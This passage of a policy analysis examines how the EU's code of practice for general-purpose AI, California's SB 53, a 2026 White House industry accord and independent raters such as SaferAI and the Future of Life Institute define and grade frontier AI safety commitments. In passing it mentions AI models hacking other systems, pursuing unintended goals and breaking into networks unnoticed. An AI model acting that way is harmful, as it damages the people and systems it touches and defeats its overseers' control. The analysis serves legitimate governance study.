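Several changes went against the companies. The chairs lengthened the period for keeping incident records after participants said 12 months was too short, and then lengthened it again. They restored a six-month deadline for updating reports on the most capable models, although they had earlier preferred a flexible trigger to avoid unnecessary work. The third draft's yearly review of whether a company keeps to its framework covered only the next 12 months. The final Code also requires the company to record each time it failed to follow the framework, and why.

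The rule on when companies may proceed with a risky model also became stricter. In the third draft, companies committed to using their risk assessment "to inform" that decision. Under the final Code, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

### "State of the art" and "best practice"

Many of the Code's duties depend on what counts as good enough. If that meant whatever most developers do, the companies could lower the standard by all doing less. The third draft came close to setting the standard this way when it defined "state-of-the-art" as the most up-to-date methods, as judged by "relevant industry consensus" or confirmed in AI Office guidance. The Office could also list evaluation methods that were not good enough.

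Samwald and colleagues separated three terms in the final Code:

- **Best practice** means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at any given time.
- **State of the art** means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

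Suppose every large developer tests whether its models could help with cyberattacks by asking them written questions. A university group then shows that letting a model attack a practice network reveals dangers the questions miss. Written questions are still best practice because developers accept them, but the practice network is closer to the state of the art. A signatory that must use state-of-the-art evaluations cannot justify keeping written questions on the grounds that its competitors use them.

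*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' published commitments and practices. This kind of comparison can help outsiders establish what is common among developers, but it cannot settle what the state of the art is, because that may exist only in a laboratory or a research paper.

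The stricter term, "state of the art", applies mainly to finding and measuring risks. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, draw out their hidden abilities, model how harm could happen and estimate risk. Their frameworks must also be state of the art, but their safeguards only have to be "appropriate". The third draft required state-of-the-art safeguards too, although the chairs added that safeguards need not always reduce every risk as far as possible.

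A company could therefore use the most advanced test to discover that its model is dangerous, and then protect the public with safeguards that are merely common among developers. The Code limits this by requiring safeguards to keep the risk acceptable even when people deliberately try to defeat them, so a common method that fails is not appropriate. The chapter's introduction also says that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

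The new definitions removed industry consensus from the meaning of state of the art, moving away from what developers would find easiest. But they also removed the AI Office's explicit power to confirm which methods qualify and to list those that don't. A company first judges for itself where the forefront lies and records its reasons, which the Office can ask to see. The Office can still issue guidance on the AI Act, and signatories accept that they must read the Code in line with it. Until the Office issues such guidance, a dispute over whether a method is state of the art will probably depend on expert opinion, and developers employ many of the experts.

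### What companies still define

The most important choice left to companies is how much risk to accept. Under the final Code, each company defines its own risk levels and explains how it will use them to decide whether a model is acceptable. For the four listed risks, the levels must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what probability of a catastrophe is too high.

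Under the Code, as under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds. A company must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, which is close to the Seoul wording. The Code adds a regulator, the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework and can question the company's reasoning. That makes an absurdly high threshold harder to defend, but the Code gives the AI Office no figure to replace it with.

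The Code sets a clearer minimum for security. The third draft required companies to meet at least level 3 on RAND's security scale, to keep well-resourced non-state attackers from stealing a model. Companies that foresaw stronger attackers had to work towards level 4. In the final Code, each company writes its own security goal, which must cover threats from insiders and from an outside team roughly equal to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The final Code drops the reference to level 4, so a company that fears theft by a state has more freedom to decide how much protection is enough. But the detailed security measures, which were illustrations in the draft, became the default, and a company that departs from one must achieve the same objective in another way.

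Companies also decide whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. In the third draft, the chairs warned that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", asked for critical feedback, and limited one of their two exemptions to models derived directly from a safe predecessor. The final Code drops that condition and applies a single test of similarity throughout. If a model passes, the company doesn't have to get an outside evaluation, give researchers access after release or publish a summary. To pass, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't raise the risk, and create no materially different danger. A company's new flagship will usually score higher than the old one, so the exemption should mostly benefit smaller and cheaper models. But the company runs the comparison itself,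 and the earlier model may be one it released before the Code existed and never assessed under it.

### What the pattern shows about influence

Companies had the most success with requests about how much they must document, how early they must report and how specific the Code's instructions are. They had the least success when they asked to remove a central duty, such as external assessment, or one of the four listed risks. If companies had controlled the text, external assessment would have been the obvious clause to remove, because it lets outsiders contradict them shortly before a launch.

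The pattern could also have arisen if companies had little lobbying power. Drafters who want a workable document will cut duplicate paperwork when the people who must fill it in explain the problem, and will resist requests that defeat the document's purpose. For example, the developers' objection to the adequacy assessments was sensible, and the chairs agreed with part of it before the lobbying paper appeared. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture requires a consistent turn away from the public interest, and the changes to the text are not enough to show that.

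This explanation fits the changes on publication less well. Most large developers already published their frameworks, so the duty would have added little burden, and the chairs did not claim it was unworkable. The changes let developers publish less in future and gave the public nothing in return. The chairs gave a legal reason, which may be the true one, since the AI Act mostly requires companies to report to the AI Office, not the public. But they kept external assessment despite a similar legal objection, so they did not always treat the Act as a limit on what the Code could include.

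IAPP reports Benifei's view that developers had won "important concessions" and therefore had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". That describes the bargain fairly, but the concessions probably began before outsiders had any text to compare. One consideration for choosing systemic risks in the second draft was whether developers or others had already shown that the risks could be assessed. Under the same draft, companies were to build on the safety frameworks that others had published. Company practice had therefore shaped the Code's structure by then.

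The public also lost more than the AI Office did. The AI Office kept its right to see complete frameworks and model reports, and gained longer records and more regular updates. The public lost the indicators, the common scale of risk and the general duty to publish. A regulator with legal powers can fill those gaps by asking a company for more information, but a journalist, a customer or an independent rater has to rely on what the company chooses to release.

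## United States rules that rely on company-written frameworks

The EU appointed experts to write its Code, but California and the White House have left most of the writing to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act does the same, according to Gallagher, who thinks legislators could pass these laws only by building on what the industry already did. Like British officials in 2023, the legislators started from an existing company practice. They made it compulsory, but each company still decides most of what its framework promises.

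### Who decides what best practice is

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Recognised bodies set national and international standards, but the clause does not specify who determines the industry's consensus.

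Developers are in the best position to determine industry consensus, because a practice becomes consensus when they adopt it. An industry association could write the consensus down, and so could an outside group such as METR, which surveys company policies for common elements. But a survey can only describe what companies do. If they all stopped using outside testers, the next survey would show no consensus for outside testing. The Code chairs avoided this problem by removing "relevant industry consensus" from their definition of state of the art.

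The clause also asks for little. A company has to describe its approach to best practices, which is not the same as adopting them.

METR's example is a template that developers can adapt to meet both the Code and SB 53, based on those two texts and METR's survey of company policies. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either text. It also said that it did not consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A framework written to satisfy the rules can therefore fall well short of what its writers consider safe.

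### Disputes over whether companies followed their frameworks

The duty to follow a published framework is useful only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model with that classification, meaning safeguards against the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz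 and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

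Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and the vaguer the rules are, the harder it is to show that the company broke them.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and already had a detailed safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. But just before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher writes that this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic broke no legally binding promise when it dropped its pause commitment two months later.

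The Midas Project argues that Anthropic responded to a binding law by trying to minimise its commitments. Gallagher expects other developers to do the same because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

Companies have an ordinary legal reason to keep two documents. A company can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so its lawyers will prefer duties it is sure to meet. A separate voluntary policy leaves room for more ambitious promises that the company may later need to revise. The criticism still applies, because the most demanding promises remain outside the law.

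The fine itself can hardly explain much of a company's caution. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Basu reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A public finding that a company had broken a safety law might hurt it far more by driving away customers and damaging its reputation.

xAI did put a demanding promise, its numerical limit on dishonesty, into the framework it wrote for SB 53, but later dropped it. A company can thus avoid a demanding legal duty either by leaving it out at the start or by revising it later.

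### The White House accord

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. On 29 September that year, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

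*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The accord sets out four layers of control, and the companies agreed dates for them in December.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
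| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
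| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

The accord sets no penalties (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The accord mentions that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord is firmer on oversight than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had also joined. It calls for an independent auditor and an independent board committee, whereas Seoul signatories only had to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". But the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include no threshold for intolerable risk and no promise to stop if a model exceeds one.

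### Who wrote the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord, according to two news outlets. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before the signing. According to Stan, Zuckerberg talked to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text. Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the wording.

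The sources are unnamed, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but several people gave two outlets matching accounts of who did the drafting. Their accounts are more direct evidence of company authorship than there is for the UK's 2023 list, the Seoul commitments or the Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but little more than a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the main American counterpart. He told reporters that the aim was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that he chose terms few companies would refuse. Microsoft and Amazon still did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies had signed the Code in full, so they may have declined for reasons other than the accord's strictness.

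The industry also had political ties to the administration. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. These donations may have helped the companies be heard, but nothing links the donations to the wording.

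Whether this was capture depends on whether it left the public worse off. The same Reuters report cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. An accord without penalties does little to address those concerns. But Trump had resisted new safety rules, so the realistic alternative may have been no agreement. In that case, the public was not worse off for having an accord that Zuckerberg wrote.

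### Who is writing the minimum standards

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss the accord. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed the deadlines together.

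The signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement does not specify who will write these standards, which are due in January, but the word "internal" suggests that the companies will. The accord also suggests this, since it has the companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

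It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards. If each writes its own, there could be six different minimums, each set by the company it applies to.

An industry body could set common standards. Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were considering a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up such an organisation. By 20 October, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the leading companies as already creating a national structure to govern themselves.

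Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several leading developers founded in 2023. This claim needs confirmation because the article comes from a small technology site and the Reuters report does not mention the arrangement. Even if the claim is correct, communication through the Forum is not evidence that the Forum is drafting anything.

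The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. Unless the advisers finish early, the companies will have settled their first standards before the government has its own assessment of the risks.

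### The case for flexible rules

Defenders of both SB 53 and the accord argue that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Dean Ball, who has proposed a system of private governance for AI, considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks policymakers cannot yet define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Vance made a related case for the accord, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

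The timetable gives this argument some support. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have standards four months after signing the accord, whereas the EU took over nine months after its first plenary to produce the Code. The accord's language on hacking was also a quick response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", Basu reported, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying on the day of the signing that the technology "has very real risks".

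Flexibility is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, since a test can become obsolete within months, but it is a weaker reason to let companies choose the result they must achieve. For example, a rule that no model may break into outside systems during testing would not go out of date when the tests change.

### What the auditors will check

Critics mainly worry that auditors will measure companies against rules the companies wrote. Gallagher made this argument about independent auditing in general. She wrote that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic had designed the framework to be easy to pass. She agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write technical standards, but thinks the companies should not write them either. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*,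 Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Suppose a company's standard is to review its models' internet activity once a week. If an auditor confirms that staff carried out every review, the company passes, even though a model could break into another company's network on a Tuesday and go unnoticed until Friday. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own standard and need not consider whether weekly reviews are enough.

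The order of the deadlines makes this more likely. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing what it will audit against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and her recommendation of minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation could bring her firm business.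 But readers can check her description of the gap against the accord's published text. She welcomes the accord overall and objects to the missing rules for auditors, not to companies writing the standards.

Even an audit against a company's own rules would be an improvement. The disputes over OpenAI's and Google's models, and xAI's release of a model that broke the company's published limit, all concerned whether companies had done what they promised. An auditor with access to internal records could have investigated before release. But Anthropic already has a reason under SB 53 to put less into the document that binds it. Auditors could have the same effect on the January standards, because a company has a reason to promise less if it expects someone to check every promise.

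## How independent raters choose what to grade against

Independent raters can choose the standards they grade against, while the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will probably use standards the companies wrote themselves. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used the UK government's list, and OpenAI scored 74%. Other raters have not started from government guidance. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to judge. Guidelight AI Standards writes its own standards.

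### The 2024 rubric

A rater who sets government guidance aside needs another standard to grade against. In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, but they did not grade any company with it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that general criteria such as robustness name important properties but don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Suppose a company promises to test each model for help with cyberattacks and to have a senior manager review the results. One grader might call this robust because a senior person is responsible, while another might mark it down because nobody outside the company takes part. Both readings fit the criterion, and a company that gets a C cannot tell what would earn it a B.

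Later raters dealt with this problem in different ways. SaferAI broke the general criteria into a long checklist. The Future of Life Institute relies on experts' judgement and averages their grades.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

At SaferAI, Stelling and her colleagues graded the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others. It combines long-standing practices from high-risk industries with newer ones from AI companies.

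The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. The last column of this table shows the score a hypothetical company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks.

| Part | What a framework should describe | Median score | Every best provision combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
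| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, and measurable signs that it is near that limit | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security, and checks that both keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

One criterion asks whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, at least in words. For example, a company could set a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons and a maximum financial loss from cyberattacks. The researchers looked for specific elements like these and gave one of seven possible scores between 0% and 100%. Two people scored first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores, so a company that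 disagrees with a score can see why it was given.

Anthropic came first with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored 18% or less, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers gave lower marks for promises that leave a company free to do nothing, such as a statement that it "may consider" pausing development. They also criticised the phrase "as appropriate", which appears in the Seoul commitments. A company that closely copied the Seoul wording would therefore have kept its promise to the governments but lost marks with SaferAI.

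The imaginary company's 51% helps separate what companies could do now from what nobody does yet. The company would get OpenAI's 63% for covering known risks, the best mark of the twelve, but no more than 10% for finding dangers that nobody has yet identified, because no framework did better. A company could nearly triple the median score by copying its competitors, but it would still get only about half of full marks.

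Governance has the most room for improvement. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines have long had such arrangements, so an AI company could adopt them without waiting for new research. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the imaginary company would score only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development. A low score there therefore reflects the state of the field as well as the company's efforts.

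Aviation and nuclear power may not be fair models, because those industries learned from accidents over decades, while AI companies have to prepare for abilities their models do not have yet. Stelling and colleagues accept this difference, but they think it calls for more advance planning because some AI accidents could be too large or too permanent to learn from. They describe their criteria as "aspirational" and write that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Their argument is a good reason to ask companies to state a limit on risk, but it does not show that anyone can yet estimate the risk well enough to know whether a model is within that limit.

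The study also measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could score well by setting clear thresholds that are far too high, or by promising an outside audit and choosing a weak auditor. It could also break its promises without losing marks. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. Conversely, a company that manages risks carefully but writes little about it will score badly.

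SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which then came third, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. The researchers disclosed their help, which may simply have made the framework better, and the published reasoning lets anyone check the marks. But a company that gets advice from its grader is likely to learn what the grader wants to see.

Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

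### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

The Institute's staff collected evidence on each company from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

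The reviewers also saw which parts of the Code, and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, related to each domain. This was only for context. The Institute told them it did not set grading thresholds and encouraged them to use their own judgement. A company could therefore follow the Code fully and still get a poor grade if the reviewers thought the Code was too weak.

These are the overall grades from the last two editions, along with grades for the two Summer 2026 domains most relevant here. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

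| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
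| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The letter grades make some small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Meta's rise and xAI's fall were much larger and probably reflect real differences in the evidence the reviewers saw.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework is harder to explain, because it rose from C+ to B- between the two editions even though Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in the meantime. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening such pledges, and the Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. The reviewers may have thought that other improvements, such as Anthropic's commitments to outside audits, outweighed the loss. Or the grade may have risen because two of the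 eight reviewers from Winter 2025 had left and one new reviewer had joined. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The main drawback of relying on a panel is that readers cannot retrace the experts' reasoning as they can with SaferAI's 780 scores, although experts can take account of things no checklist anticipated. The reviewers' backgrounds also shape their judgements, as the Institute acknowledges. Most of the seven are university researchers who work on AI safety or governance. One, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute chose people without conflicts of interest, but people who have made AI risk their career may well expect more of companies than the average member of the public.

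The Future of Life Institute chooses its own indicators, so it can go beyond what governments have asked for. In 2026, it added indicators on military uses of AI and on how companies respond to serious incidents. It also records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Few companies trying to build superintelligence are likely to sign the statement. A critic could reasonably say this indicator measures agreement with a political position more than it measures safety practice, though it is only one of ten in its domain.

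The whole existential safety domain also goes beyond official guidance. The Institute included it because it considers planning for existential risk urgent, and it notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. All nine companies got a D+ or worse in this domain, and six got an F. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Institute said companies could improve by presenting a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than humans, or by making clear that they do not intend to build it. The second option requires no scientific breakthrough, but several of these companies would have to give up what they were founded to do.

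The Institute also says that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Companies rarely publish enough about how well they protect their model weights, so the Institute does not grade this. The Leverhulme graders did grade security, but only from what the companies chose to write.

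### Guidelight's own standards

Guidelight AI Standards, founded by two former OpenAI employees, writes standards for how companies should develop frontier AI safely and also assesses companies. According to *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Kwon does both kinds of work as a member of Guidelight's research staff. He previously worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI and on language models at LG AI Research, part of the South Korean electronics group.

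An organisation that applies a standard it wrote can explain what an ambiguous clause was meant to say and correct it in the next version. The Leverhulme graders could not do this with the UK's list. But the organisation could also change its interpretation of a clause after seeing a company's answer. Publishing the standards before the assessments and giving reasons for each grade would make such changes easier to spot.

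Former employees of a developer may know which safety practices work inside a company and which are documented but not followed. Their knowledge comes from the industry, like much of the expertise behind government guidance, but they no longer have to defend an employer's product. They may also have strong views about the company they left. Neither their industry background nor such views are evidence that Guidelight's standards are too lenient or too harsh. Readers can judge the standards by whether they include good reasons for their requirements.

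### How far companies fall short of the Code

In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' safety practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the Code. It named four basic requirements that companies still failed to meet:

- independent oversight;
- transparent threat modelling, meaning an open account of how a model could cause serious harm;
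- measurable thresholds;
- clear rules about which results trigger which safeguards.

Four of the eight companies in that edition had not signed the Code: Meta and the three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They could be expected to fall short of it because they had not agreed to follow it, and the Institute recommended that all four sign it or consider doing so. The more important evidence comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which were covered by full signatures and had the three highest grades. The Code already requires measurable levels for its four listed risks, but the Institute recommended that each of these three companies make its thresholds more concrete or measurable.

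The Institute gave these three companies similar advice again in the Summer 2026 edition. It told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make theirs measurable. It noted that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes the final decision.

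SaferAI's results support this. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and companies often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some provisions of the Code, but they did not align the two. They suggest that future researchers could do so to help assess compliance.

None of this proves that a particular signatory has broken the Code. The Institute's panel did not check companies against it clause by clause, and the reviewers may want more precise thresholds than the Code demands. Companies may also have improved since the Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Winter edition on 8 November 2025, nine months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

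The largest uncertainty comes from what companies are allowed to keep private, since signatories have to publish at most summaries of the documents they send to the AI Office. A company could include measurable thresholds in the document it sends but only vague ones on its website. An outside rater would then mark it down for lacking a practice it follows. The AI Office could check for this because it can compare the two documents.

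### Why the scores are not comparable

The table shows how three of the gradings differ. They use different scales, and they would still measure different things if all their scores were converted to percentages.

| Rater | Origin of the yardstick | Evidence used | Are full marks attainable today? | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023 | The UK government's list of practices | Six companies' published policies | Possible for most practices, though some do not suit companies that release model weights | 48% to 82% |
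| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Risk management in AI and other high-risk industries | Twelve companies' safety frameworks only | Not by copying others: every best provision combined scores 51% | 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Its own and borrowed indicators, weighed by experts | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a company survey | Unlikely: no company got above D+ for existential safety | 0.33 to 2.66 out of 4.3 |

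Anthropic came first in all three gradings, with 82%, 34% and a C+. The two percentages measure different things. In 2023, the Leverhulme graders assessed whether Anthropic's policies matched a government's suggestions, while in 2025 SaferAI assessed whether its framework matched the standards of industries with decades of practice. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's safety policies became worse. Under the Leverhulme Centre's letter grades, where anything below 50% was an F, all twelve companies in SaferAI's study would have failed.

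Two raters can disagree even when they look for the same things. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel decides the grades. In Winter 2025, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each in this domain, while SaferAI gave them 34%, 33% and 20%. The panel probably compared the frameworks with what it thought a responsible AI company should do, whereas SaferAI gave marks for each specific commitment it found in the text.

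The choice of evidence can also change how companies rank. In SaferAI's study, Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The watchdog AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Institute also ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at frameworks, and that Meta's made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. The other two raters also considered model cards and safety research. SaferAI's ranking is therefore more useful for finding out what a company has promised, while the broader ratings are more useful for judging what it does.

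All three gradings in the table put Anthropic ahead, but this is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The Institute borrowed indicators and evidence from SaferAI and used AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. The field is also small, and people's affiliations overlap. Robert Trager, who joined the Institute's panel in 2026, holds a post at GovAI, where Guidelight's Kwon once worked. A mistaken assumption shared by this group could affect several ratings at once.

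### Whether guidance limits anyone's grade yet

None of the gradings in the table shows a ceiling problem, where companies bunch at the top of a scale that cannot record anything better. Even on the UK's list, the only one of the three standards that a government wrote, the best company missed 18% of the available points. For now, the companies' own practices limit their overall grades more than the contents of official guidance do.

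The Institute does, however, have one indicator for signing the Code and another for the Seoul commitments. The Code indicator records only whether a company has signed, so a company that does far more than the Code requires gets no extra credit there.

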